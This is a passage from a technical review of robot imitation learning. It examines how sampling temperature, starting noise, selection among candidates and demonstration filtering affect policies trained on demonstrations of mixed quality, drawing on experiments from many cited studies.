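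In practice, policies may rarely face such a choice. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled many actions from flow policies in states where several actions seemed reasonable. In each state, they found a single cluster. They also compared random starting noise with zero noise and with the average of 64 sampled actions. Averaging should work badly if the actions form separate modes.

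| Task | Random noise | Zero noise | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen jobs | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hanging a tool | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Pan and colleagues argue that demonstrations are sparse compared with the number of possible observations, so the data rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The policy learns one action for each observation and may switch abruptly between actions as the observation changes. It then follows different demonstrators' habits in slightly different states, and changing the temperature or starting noise cannot select between them.

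They also estimated the return that followed each sampled action, and high returns were no more common near the centre of the cluster than farther out. This is close to the direct test that Ajay and colleagues' proposal lacked, and it does not support the idea that more typical actions are better. But it covers only a few states, and distance from the centre only roughly approximates likelihood. Pan and colleagues show in an illustration that a flow policy can learn both modes when the data are denser and the demonstrations truly conflict.

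Other experiments have also found benefits from reducing the starting noise. On LIBERO, Lee and colleagues raised the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, from 93.8% to 95.7% by starting from zero. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot's average return rose from under 20 to above 32 when random starting noise was replaced with zero. Unlike a policy cloned from demonstrations, that policy was trained with reinforcement learning, so reward had already shaped its central behaviour.

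Lee and colleagues got a better result by removing only part of the noise. The starting noise contains a separate random value for each command in a block. If these values average above or below zero, they push the whole movement in one direction, and the same noise pushes in much the same direction whatever the robot sees. Subtracting the average gave 96.7%, higher than any uniform reduction they tried. Lowering the temperature shrinks all the noise equally, which seems an imprecise way to remove this error.

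They also trained the policy to give similar outputs for opposite starting noises. Together, the two changes raised success on a real robot from 40% to 68%, with 50 attempts for each version. Lee and colleagues warn that this training may remove useful variety when a task has several valid solutions.

Another line of work replaces the Gaussian starting distribution. Kang and colleagues' method starts from recent or forecast actions but still adds some random noise. They treat the scale of that noise as a way to trade commitment to one course of action against keeping several open. In *Flowing With Purpose*, Machado, Chapin and colleagues (2026) predict what kind of movement comes next and start from a distribution learned for that kind. Their policy succeeded in 86.7% of attempts on a real robot, compared with 63.3% for ordinary flow matching. Both papers' comparisons with smaller policies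 involve training from scratch. In *The Gaussian Is Enough*, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026) also found gains from better starting distributions when training from scratch, but almost none when they fine-tuned large pretrained policies, in more than 100,000 simulated attempts.

Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and searches for a good starting noise vector. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, tried many noise vectors, kept the one that earned the most reward, and used it for every action. The chosen vector beat random noise on 46 of 51 tasks. They also tested six vectors on a real robot picking up a block, with 25 attempts each. The best one raised success from 80% to 98% in new attempts, while with another the robot succeeded only 2 times in 50.

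These large differences seem to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that starting noise hardly matters. The results may differ because their random noise changed with every block, so its effects partly cancelled, whereas a fixed vector pushes the policy the same way throughout an attempt. If the policy tends to reach slightly too far left, one vector will keep correcting the error and another will keep making it worse. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting a constant bias rather than choosing a better mode.

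Related methods choose new noise for each situation. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) trains a separate sampler to choose the noise based on what the robot observes. *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (2026) runs the flow backwards from a reference action to find noise that produces it. Averaging that noise over the block and repeating the average worked about as well, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the average accounts for much of the steering effect.

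Patil and colleagues' search can find only behaviour that the policy can already produce, and it needs a way to judge the attempts. One vector nearly always picked up the block and another nearly always missed it, but both were equally easy to sample, and the search could distinguish them only by their record of successes and failures.

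## When the most likely behaviour is not the best

Favouring likely behaviour improves a policy only if the common behaviour in its training data tends to be good. When demonstrators choose from a short list, this depends on how many of them chose well. For continuous movements, it also depends on how precisely they repeated their movements, because probability density is highest where recordings lie close together.

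### A precise minority and a scattered majority

Suppose operators have two well-separated ways of placing a gripper, and a single number gives its position. Good demonstrations make up 30% of the data and have a standard deviation of 0.1 around their average. Bad ones make up the other 70% and have a standard deviation of 1. Under global tempering with sharpening factor $k$, a Gaussian mode with share $w$ and spread $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions gets a total weight proportional to

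$$w^{k}\,\sigma^{-d(k-1)}.$$

With $d = 1$ and $k = 2$, the good mode has a weight of $0.3^2/0.1 = 0.9$ and the bad mode has a weight of $0.7^2/1 = 0.49$, so the good mode's share rises from 30% to 65%.

| Share of the good mode | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global tempering, spreads of 0.1 and 1 | 30% | 65% | 97% |
| Global tempering, equal spreads | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Local tempering, any spreads | 30% | 30% | 30% |

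Global tempering favours the mode with the higher peak, and a peak's height is proportional to $w/\sigma^d$. In one dimension, the good minority gains only if the bad demonstrations are more than 2.3 times as spread out as the good ones. In ten dimensions, 9% more spread in each dimension is enough. A block of robot commands contains hundreds of numbers, though they are strongly correlated and so behave like far fewer. In such spaces, true global tempering would depend much more on how tightly the demonstrations in each mode cluster than on how many there are.

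A discrete action has no spread, so only its total probability matters. Policies that divide continuous commands into bins fall between the discrete and continuous cases. With bins 0.1 wide, the fullest bin in the good mode holds about 11% of the probability and the fullest in the bad mode about 3%, so greedy sampling picks the good placement. If each bin is wide enough to hold a whole mode, greedy sampling picks the bad placement, because its bin holds 70% of the probability and the good placement's holds 30%.

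### Is skilled behaviour more consistent?

Global tempering has a justification if good behaviour is usually more precise than bad behaviour. Studies of sport support that premise. In *Motor Experts Care about Consistency and Are Reluctant to Change Motor Outcome*, Kast and Leukel (2016) compared 19 handball players, each with at least 12 years in club teams, with 18 people who did not play ball sports. Each person threw 50 balls at a target 30 cm wide from 3.5 metres away. The handball players' throws varied less in horizontal direction (P = 0.01). *Inter-task transfer of prism adaptation depends on exposed task mastery* reports the same difference for dart players on a throwing task. In *Motor learning in real-world pool billiards*, the ball's direction and people's body movements became less variable with practice.

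These tasks have one target and roughly one way of hitting it, so they show that skill makes execution more precise but provide little evidence about choosing the right strategy. Consistency can also persist after it stops being useful. When Kast and Leukel used prism glasses to shift everyone's view sideways, the handball players took longer than the novices to correct their aim.

The evidence from robot demonstrations is less clear. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) measured how much recorded actions differed in similar states in demonstrations by the Robomimic operators. On the nut task, the variance was 0.062 for the better pair of operators, 0.099 for the okay pair and 0.061 for the worse pair. On the can task, it was 0.066, 0.079 and 0.063. The worse operators were about as consistent as the better ones on this measure, yet policies trained on their data did much worse, succeeding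 on the nut task 2% of the time instead of 36%. The paper suggests that measuring one step at a time misses differences in strategy. The worse operators grasped various parts of the nut instead of its handle, and each of those grasps could look consistent from one moment to the next.

Smoothness is another possible sign of skill. *Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) argues from research on human movement that skilled motion is smooth, and that keeping the smoothest demonstrations can reduce disagreement between recorded actions. One of its two smoothness measures, spectral arc length, scores how jagged the frequency spectrum of the hand's speed is.

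*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested this measure on the can task. The measure ranked a random recording by the better operators above one by the worse operators 95.2% of the time, but ranking recordings by length alone did so 95.7% of the time. Among recordings of similar length, the measure's score fell to 62.8%, which chance could explain. On these recordings, a cruder measure, average jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), scored 89.6%, and it scored the same on the nut task. Skilled operators seem to move more smoothly at a given pace, although the matched comparisons included only 7 recordings by the worse operators on one task and 13 on the other.

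Even this supports low temperatures only indirectly, because density depends on how well recordings agree with each other, not on how smooth each one is. An operator who moves smoothly but takes a different path each time does not produce a narrow mode.

### Pausing: a habit that is consistent and bad

The most consistent behaviour in the data is sometimes bad. People controlling a robot often pause before a difficult movement, and a policy that copies the pause may never start moving again. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) studied this in nine simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The main policy idled at some point in 84.9% of its failed attempts.

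When the policy idles, it might be switching rapidly between conflicting actions or repeating the same useless one. The variance of its sampled actions was 0.00038 in idle states and 0.0023 in others, which supports the second explanation. Idling is a narrow mode, with about a sixth of the usual variance, so a lower temperature would probably strengthen it.

A harmless pause in the demonstrations can become permanent in the policy. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several policies to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost arm. The operator typically stayed still for the first 2.8 seconds, or 84 frames, of each recording. At the starting position, the data therefore contain about 84 examples of staying still for each example of setting off. A policy that chose an action every frame in these proportions would wait about 3 seconds on average, much as the operator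 did, but a greedy policy, which always chooses the most likely action, would never move.

One of the policies behaved almost like the greedy one, although Cowling didn't lower the temperature. Diffusion Policy, a widely used diffusion model for robot control, failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. When Cowling cut the opening pause from the recordings, the policy failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts, and its successes rose from 3 in 110 to 49 in 150.

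Copying the data's proportions can't explain so much freezing. The policy carried out 24 frames at a time, and more than a quarter of the 24-frame blocks that begin during a typical pause include the start of the movement, so a policy that matched the data should almost always have started moving within the 30 seconds allowed. Like the policy that always slid the recycling bin, this one seems to have exaggerated the more common behaviour.

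Two other policies, ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$, started in all 610 attempts after training on the same untrimmed recordings. ACT acts in blocks of 100 frames, longer than the typical pause, so most of its training examples from the starting position include some movement. That may explain why ACT always started, but not why $\pi_{0.5}$ did, since it uses blocks of 50 frames. SmolVLA, a smaller pretrained model, also uses 50-frame blocks and failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts.

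Removing every pause from the data is risky. Chen and colleagues removed small movements from the recordings and had the policy carry out longer blocks of actions, after which only 3.5% of failures involved idling. But this often lowered the overall success rate, probably because precise work needs small movements.

It worked better to leave the policy unchanged and nudge the robot back towards its initial position whenever it stopped. This raised success by 4.4 percentage points on average in simulation and by 15 to 35 points on a real task of inserting a connector. Adding random noise to the actions helped less, so raising the temperature may not be the best way to end a pause either.

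Failed attempts can look orderly too. Bassi examined 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the can task, of which 18.4% succeeded. Kulkarni and colleagues' other smoothness measure, the distance between a movement and a smoothed copy of it, ranked failures as cleaner more often than successes. In one failed attempt that Bassi plotted, the hand hovered at one height while the gripper repeatedly opened and closed. In the successful attempt, the hand made a long, sweeping movement to reach and grasp the can, which was harder for a smooth curve to follow. Tidy movement therefore shouldn't be treated as success, although this comparison doesn't measure how likely either trajectory was.

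### Shared mistakes and rare good moves

When most demonstrators make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes a discrete policy repeat it more often. For example, Maia's top choice is sometimes a blunder that human players make.

Low temperatures can also suppress a good move that few people know. Suppose 5% of attempts use a careful two-stage grasp that works 95% of the time, and the rest use a direct grasp that works 60% of the time. Sampling at $k = 2$ cuts the share of careful grasps from 5% to 0.3%. Conditioning on success raises it only to 8%, because the direct grasp also succeeds often. In a continuous space, low-temperature sampling could still select the careful grasp if the people who use it are precise enough.

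There is little direct evidence that policies lose rare expert moves in this way. The closest is from the language-model experiment, where much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from tokens that the base model had not ranked first. However, nobody showed that those tokens came from a few unusually skilled writers.

A model can also rank a good move too low even when its demonstrator usually made that move. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) show in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* how this can happen when the good move is hard to learn. They trained small transformers to navigate a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At the junction, the training paths took the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start the other 30%.

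The correct branch changes from one example to the next and is hard for the network to predict. If it can't predict the branch at all, it minimises its training loss by dividing the 70% equally among the branches, which gives each 14%. Going back keeps its 30%, so it becomes the most likely action and a greedy policy always chooses it, even though the demonstrator chose to go forward more than twice as often.

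The trained networks looped heavily at low temperatures. Higher temperatures reduced the looping, but accuracy stayed close to chance, because randomness adds no information about which branch is right. A robot might have the same problem if its camera doesn't show which way a part is tilted. It would split its probability among several corrections, and doing nothing could be more likely than any one of them.

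### Tasks that need variety

Sometimes the best policy is random. Anyone who always plays rock in rock–paper–scissors will lose to an opponent who notices. If the demonstrators mix their moves well, sampling at a low temperature makes a clone of them easier to beat.

Randomness can also make up for missing memory. Suppose a robot is looking for a tool that is in the left drawer 60% of the time and in the right drawer 40% of the time. Each drawer closes after the robot looks inside, and the policy doesn't remember which one it opened. If it picks the left drawer with probability $q$, it needs on average

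$$\frac{0.6}{q} + \frac{0.4}{1-q}$$

looks to find the tool. Opening the drawers in the proportions 60% and 40% takes 2.0 looks. Sharpening these probabilities raises the average to 2.2 at $k = 2$ and 3.1 at $k = 4$. A greedy policy opens the left drawer every time, so in 40% of attempts it never finds the tool. A policy with memory would simply try the other drawer next.

Real robots do get stuck like this. Chen and colleagues found that a diffusion policy kept moving more than their main policy did, but could go on retrying a failed strategy. Nudging the robot when this happened raised success from 46.7% to 56.7% on one task and from 58.3% to 63.3% on another. With 60 attempts per condition, either gain could be due to chance.

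### Sharpening too far

Even when the most likely behaviour is good at each step, extreme sharpening can produce a bad sequence, a long-standing problem in language models. Pipis and colleagues credit Holtzman and colleagues (2020) with drawing attention to it by showing that low-temperature sampling and beam search, which searches for highly probable text, can produce bland and repetitive writing.

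The problem has returned in models that write long chains of reasoning. Pipis and colleagues tested several on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if it repeated a 30-token sequence at least 20 times. All of them looped at low temperatures. With greedy sampling, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in 4%. The smaller model looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

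A model that copied its teacher perfectly would loop only as often as the teacher does, so errors in learning must cause much of the looping. Each repetition also raises the probability that the model assigns to the same words coming next.

Model providers therefore usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 cut looping from 28.8% to 18.0% for Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per weight, and raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The smaller Qwen3-8B, compressed the same way, looped almost every time at both temperatures, which suggests that a moderate temperature doesn't help once compression has badly damaged a model.

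The most likely outcome can also be unlike anything in the data. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, since heads is the better guess every time, but that sequence will practically never occur. Sequences with about 60 heads are each less likely, but there are so many of them that together they have nearly all the probability. Similarly, if operators make a small correction in 10% of steps for reasons the policy can't observe, the most likely trajectory contains no corrections.

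Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, found such outcomes in image models. Their sampler, which searches for high-density images, produced pictures to which the models assigned a higher likelihood than to their normal output. Depending on the noise level at which the search began, these pictures were blank, blurry or like cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never produced anything like them. For one dataset, the model's estimate of an image's likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained.

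Image models may benefit from sampling a slightly flatter distribution. Xu and colleagues got their best pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 with $k = 0.93$, and found that higher values made pictures smoother. Sharpening reduced the average error from 7.1% to 6.7% on one dataset for estimating the distance of objects in a photograph, a task with one right answer. So the best amount of sharpening depends on whether the variation is useful detail or error.

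Robot policies seem less prone to strange peaks, judging by how well Pan and colleagues' flow policies worked with zero starting noise. Decision Diffuser did worse without noise, but Ajay and colleagues did not check whether its plans showed this problem.

### Can one tell in advance?

Neither agreement among demonstrators nor the entropy of their choices shows whether the most common action is a good one. Suppose 60% of demonstrators take one action in some state and 40% take another. The entropy is 0.97 bits whether the majority is right or wrong, but sharpening helps if the majority is right and hurts if it is wrong. If the 60% are wrong but split evenly among three different mistakes, the entropy rises to 1.92 bits, and sharpening helps because the correct action is now the most common one.

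Zhang and colleagues found low entropy in the 1500 model's chess data, which could mean that better players share more of their mistakes or that they agree more often on the good move. In robot data, low variance may also just mean that the operator is pausing.

Entropy is more useful for deciding which states to examine. Lowering the temperature will change little where 99% of the probability is on one action, but it could matter a great deal where the probability is split between two, and those two actions should be tested to see which works better. Records of who made each demonstration also help, because they show whether a common mistake comes from one person or from everyone.

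The remaining option is to score some attempts, but a small number can be misleading. Cowling ran the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls. Over twelve such pairs of runs, the number of successes differed by 2 on average, and a third of the arrangements had a different outcome the second time. Two sets of ten attempts have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

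Comparing two temperatures can therefore take many attempts. If the lower one raises success from 60% to 75%, an engineer needs about 150 attempts at each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the modes often takes far fewer. If one grasp works 90% of the time and another 20%, ten attempts with each will usually show which is better. The engineer can then select the better grasp directly, however common it is in the data.

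## Choosing among samples and filtering the demonstrations

A policy that has learned both good and bad behaviour will usually produce some of each when sampled several times. An engineer can therefore sample several actions and have the robot carry out only one, chosen either by its probability under the model or by a separate estimate of how well it will turn out. The other option is to remove bad demonstrations before training.

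### Keeping the likeliest candidate

Selection by likelihood means drawing $N$ candidates and keeping the one with the highest model probability. This has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, and a larger $N$ sharpens the distribution more. In the earlier example with three different blunders, the good action A has a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. The program keeps A whenever at least one candidate is A, which for $N = 8$ happens 98% of the time. If the demonstrators instead share a single blunder, and it has a probability of 60%, the program keeps A only when all eight candidates are A, which happens 0.07% of the time.

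For continuous actions, choosing the most likely sample favors precise actions as well as common ones, as global tempering does. In the gripper example where the good placement made up 30% of the data but was ten times as precise as the bad one, the most likely of eight candidates is good at least 92% of the time. If the two placements were equally precise, it would be good less than 1% of the time.

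An autoregressive model computes the probability of every token while sampling, so finding a candidate's log-likelihood takes little extra computation beyond summing the logarithms of those probabilities. If candidates differ in length, one usually divides the sum by the number of tokens, because it otherwise favors shorter sequences.

Flow models, and diffusion models run without fresh noise, need more work. If $x_0$ is the starting noise, $x_1$ the finished block of commands and $v$ the learned velocity, then

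$$\log p(x_1) = \log p(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v(x_t, t)\, dt .$$

The first term is a known Gaussian density. The divergence $\nabla \cdot v$ measures how quickly the flow spreads neighbouring samples apart, which lowers the density. Computing it exactly takes one derivative pass for every number in the block. A block of 50 commands with seven numbers each needs 350 passes per step, or 1,750 per candidate over five steps. A standard shortcut replaces the 350 passes with one pass in a random direction, giving an estimate that is correct on average but noisy.

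Another approximation adds noise to the finished candidate at several levels and measures how accurately the network predicts that noise. With suitable weights, the prediction errors give a lower bound on the log-likelihood. This takes many network evaluations per candidate, though they can run in parallel. For policies that turn noise into an action in a single step, Tang and colleagues point out that computing the density requires inverting the network, which may not be possible.

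One can also select a candidate without using the model's probabilities, by keeping the one in the densest neighbourhood, meaning the smallest average distance to its nearest few candidates. Sixteen candidates require only 120 distance calculations and no further network evaluations. However, the selection depends on how the distance weighs a centimetre of hand movement against the closing of the gripper, and sixteen points give only a crude estimate of density in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

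### A likelihood filter for generated trajectories

In *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used likelihood to choose whole trajectories for training data, rather than actions at run time. They fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to generate robot trajectories, and had it generate four from each starting point. They scored each trajectory by its average log-likelihood under six prediction tasks, such as predicting the next state or reconstructing the trajectory backwards from its end, and kept the highest-scoring of the four. They then trained a Decision Transformer on the real trajectories and the selected generated ones.

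On 30 tasks for a simulated robot arm, where half the recorded data came from a mediocre policy, the final policy succeeded 69.8% of the time with the filter and 62.1% without it. The best earlier method in the comparison succeeded 63.4% of the time, so generating extra data improved on it only with the filter.

The filter seems to work largely by removing unrealistic trajectories. For five of the six tasks, the log-likelihood amounts to a squared error, so a trajectory scores well if it stays close to the model's prediction. Zhao and colleagues replayed generated steps of a running robot in the simulator and found that filtering had cut the average squared error in the next state from 0.0089 to 0.0031. This is useful when a model generates its own training data, but it is little evidence that likelihood separates expert behaviour from mediocre behaviour, since a mediocre trajectory can also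 be realistic.

### Keeping the candidate with the highest estimated value

A scorer that predicts success or return can prefer a good action however rare it is, provided that the policy sometimes produces it. If each independent sample is good with probability $p$ and the scorer is perfect, the chance of ending up with a good one is

$$1 - (1-p)^N .$$

In the earlier example, the careful grasp appears in 5% of attempts and works 95% of the time, while the usual grasp works 60% of the time. The policy alone therefore succeeds 62% of the time. Choosing the better grasp among 8 samples raises this to 72%, and among 32 samples to 88%. Selecting by likelihood would almost never choose the careful grasp if probability is counted per grasp.

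Because $p$ varies from state to state, putting its average into the formula overestimates the chance of success. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 in half of all states and zero in the rest. With $N = 8$, the average of 0.3 gives 94% success, but the true figure is 50%, because drawing more samples doesn't help in states where the policy never produces a good action.

Imperfect scorers cause a bigger problem. The table shows the chance of choosing a good action when $p = 0.3$ in every state. The second scorer has the same error rates as the earlier annotators, approving 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. The program picks at random among those it approves. The third scorer is perfect except that 1% of candidates are bad actions to which it gives the highest score.

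| Samples | Perfect scorer | Scorer with random errors | Scorer with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 73% |
| 8 | 94% | 65% | 87% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 85% |
| 64 | 100% | 66% | 53% |

With random errors, success levels off at 66%, the same rate ordinary conditioning achieved with those annotators. With a blind spot, success peaks at about ten samples and then falls, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an action that the scorer overrates.

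Critics trained on a fixed dataset are prone to such blind spots where the data are sparse. Choosing among samples at least restricts the search to actions the policy produces on its own. Following the gradient of the critic's estimate has no such limit and, as Tang and colleagues warn, can lead the policy towards actions that look good only because the critic's estimate is too high.

### Intervening only at critical moments

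Mao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Success*, built a system that trains on all the mixed-quality data and improves execution at run time. Their 327 demonstrations of eight simulated tasks all succeed, but only 148 do so neatly. In the others, the operator might release an object too early or place it crookedly. Annotators labeled the short segment of each demonstration where quality mattered most as good or bad.

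A flow-matching policy was trained on all the demonstrations, and a separate critic was trained on the annotated segments to predict the quality of an action. At run time, the policy generates one action and the critic scores it. If the score is close to the average of the last few scores, the robot carries out the action. If the score suddenly rises or falls, the program treats the moment as critical, samples several more candidates, and chooses the one with the highest score.

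Mao and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if it completed the task and met every quality requirement, including correct placement and no collisions. By this standard, SmolVLA's success rate rose from 49.8% to 67.2%, and that of a larger model, GR00T N1.5, rose from 46.0% to 67.2%. On six tasks with a real arm, SmolVLA improved from 34.3% to 58.0%, with 50 attempts per task. The policy never changed, so it must already have been able to do the tasks neatly more often than it did.

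Using the critic at every step worked less well on all eight simulated tasks, even though it meant choosing among candidates more than twice as often. This is expected with an imperfect critic, because each choice is another chance to pick an overrated action. Frequent choices could also make the robot switch back and forth between ways of doing the task, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

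The annotations helped considerably. With a critic trained only on whether each episode succeeded, the success rate was 56.8%, higher than with no critic but 10 points lower than with the critic trained on annotated segments. That critic also raised success on objects it had not seen in training from 53.0% to 68.6%, although the tasks were all pick-and-place.

### The best temperature depends on what happens next

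Randomness in sampling provides alternatives when a scorer is used to choose among the samples, but without a scorer it directly affects the robot's behaviour. Suppose a policy chooses between a good and a bad action. In 80% of states, it gives the good action a probability of 70%, and in the other 20% of states, a probability of only 30%.

| Temperature | One sample | Best of six, perfect scorer |
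|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 80% | 80% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 93% |
| 1 | 62% | 98% |
| 2 | 56% | 99% |

Raising the temperature makes a single sample worse but the best of six better. At the greedy setting, all six candidates are identical, so the scorer has no effect. This example has only two actions, so even a very high temperature cannot produce a new, absurd one. A real model has a long tail of absurd actions, and if the temperature is too high, it samples them so often that few candidates are sensible.

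*Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a planner that packs objects into a simulated cupboard. One language model proposes six actions, another scores each from 0 to 100, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The robot fit 52.6% of the objects at $T = 0$, 60.0% at $T = 1.25$, and 47.0% at $T = 2$. The best setting was above 1, where the policy takes unlikely actions more often than the data would suggest.

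Hong and colleagues also varied the number of candidates. One candidate gave 53.0%, close to the result at $T = 0$, as expected if identical candidates are no better than one. Six gave 60.0% and ten gave 58.8%. They suggest that the reviewer may be less reliable when the candidates are very diverse, though the 1.2-point drop may be noise. The models also keep training while the robot works, and Hong and colleagues did not sweep the temperature without the reviewer, so the experiment doesn't show how much removing the reviewer would change the best temperature.

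The trajectory generator of Zhao and colleagues did best at a lower temperature. The final policy's success rate on the 30 arm tasks was 63.0% when they generated trajectories at $T = 0$, 67.3% at 0.2, 69.8% at 0.4 and 59.6% at 0.8. The result at $T = 0$ is close to the 62.1% they got without a filter, presumably because four identical trajectories leave nothing to filter. The optimum may be lower partly because a trajectory is long and an early error spoils everything after it, whereas the cupboard planner observes the outcome of each action before proposing the next. Neither 0.4 nor 1.25 will necessarily suit another system.

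### Three ways to filter demonstrations

Filtering before training adds no computation at run time, but it requires deciding which demonstrations are bad. Three methods from 2025 do this in quite different ways.

DemInf, from Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, looks only at the recordings. It scores demonstrations by their contribution to the mutual information between states and actions,

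$$I(S; A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S).$$

The first term is high when actions vary across the dataset. The second is low when the state largely determines the action, which makes the behaviour easier to learn. Without the first term, an operator who never moved would score very well, because their actions would be entirely predictable.

A recorded state-action pair contributes $\log_2 p(a \mid s) - \log_2 p(a)$ bits to the mutual information between states and actions. Suppose an action has a 90% probability given the state. If it is a pause that makes up 30% of the data, it contributes 1.6 bits. If it is a movement that makes up 1% of the data, it contributes 6.5 bits. Selection by likelihood would score the two equally because both have a 90% probability given the state.

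To estimate these quantities from a few hundred demonstrations, DemInf trains two small networks that compress states and blocks of actions into short vectors. It then estimates each pair's contribution from the distances to its nearest neighbours, which needs far less data than training another network. It averages these contributions over each demonstration and discards the demonstrations with the lowest averages. Hejna and colleagues report that this improved policies on Robomimic by 5% to 10%.

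Demo-SCORE, from Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, uses the robot's own attempts. The idea is that some ways of doing a task work for a person but not for the policy that imitates them, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at several points during training.
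2. Let each copy attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed. Ten attempts per copy can be enough.
3. Train very small classifiers to predict from a single state whether the attempt succeeded. Each learns from the attempts of one earlier copy, and the one that best predicts the results of the last copy is kept.
4. Average this classifier's predictions over every demonstration, discard those that score below the average for the robot's attempts, and train again.

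In simulated and real tasks with deliberately mixed strategies, this raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points.

CUPID, from Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, also starts from the robot's attempts but asks which demonstrations caused the actions in them. An *influence function* estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining. For a recorded pair $(s, a)$ and an action $a'$ that the robot took in state $s'$, the estimate is

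$$\Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top} M^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a),$$

where $\ell$ is the behaviour-cloning loss and $M$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the data. The product $-M^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the direction in which the parameters would move, and the first gradient shows how that movement would change the probability of $a'$. A positive value means that the recorded pair made the robot's action more likely.

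The influence of a whole demonstration $\xi$ on performance is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{L} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is an attempt of $L$ steps and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Demonstrations that encouraged the actions in successful attempts score high, and those that encouraged the actions in failed ones score low. An engineer removes the lowest-ranked demonstrations and trains again, or uses the same scores to choose which new recordings to add.

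The estimate is noisy with few attempts, but filtering only requires ranking helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. The ranking settled after 25 to 50 attempts on two simulated tasks, and after 50 to 100 on the two-armed hammer task.

### Better-rated data, worse policies

Agia and colleagues compared all three methods using diffusion policies on Robomimic's multi-human data, where each demonstration has a quality rating based on its operator. DemInf was the best at keeping highly rated demonstrations, but policies trained on CUPID's selections, which had lower ratings, performed as well or better. Combining CUPID's score with a measure of quality worked best, and beat selection by the ratings themselves in three of five comparisons.

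One reason may be that the ratings rate operators, not individual demonstrations, and a weak operator sometimes records a good demonstration. Another is that clumsy demonstrations cover a wider range of states. Demo-SCORE did relatively poorly here because successful and failed attempts passed through similar states, so its classifier had little information to tell them apart.

How much filtering helped depended on the task. On the hammer task, a policy trained on less than a third of the 300 demonstrations beat the published diffusion policy. On the easiest task, lifting a block, about 15% of the data was enough. On the nut task, almost every demonstration was worth keeping, so even a perfect ranking would have helped little.

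Agia and colleagues also designed three tasks for a real robot arm and tested each policy 25 times. In the first task, policies learned to tie a rope in a figure of eight from demonstrations of mixed quality. CUPID improved the success rate by 38% on average, and adding the quality measure improved it further.

The second was the recycling-bin task described earlier, where the original policy always slid the bin and failed. CUPID raised the success rate to between 84% and 88% by removing sliding demonstrations or adding ones that picked up the bin. Demo-SCORE could not run because its classifier needs some successes to learn from. DemInf rated the pick-up demonstrations lower because they varied more, and its policy kept sliding. Lowering the temperature would also have favoured sliding, because it was both more common and more consistent.

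In the third task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The horizontal demonstrations mostly had a white background, so the policy tended to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, and succeeded 44% of the time. Demo-SCORE's classifier associated failure with the stacked book, which was present in the failures but didn't cause them. CUPID traced the failures to horizontal demonstrations with a white background, and removing some of those raised success to 84%.

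Agia and colleagues designed these tasks so that the data would contain an identifiable fault, and such large gains are unlikely on an ordinary dataset. The last two tasks still show that a good demonstration isn't always useful for training. The sliding and the horizontal pulls were fine as demonstrations, but there were too many of them for the test conditions.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Labels | Robot attempts | Extra computation |
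|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | None | None | Almost none for autoregressive models |
| Selection by likelihood | None | None | Several samples per decision, plus density estimates for diffusion |
| Selection by a critic | Rewards or quality annotations | None, if the critic learns from recordings | Training a critic; several samples per decision |
| Conditioning, with or without guidance | A return or quality label for the recordings | None | Training with labels; guidance adds a second prediction per step |
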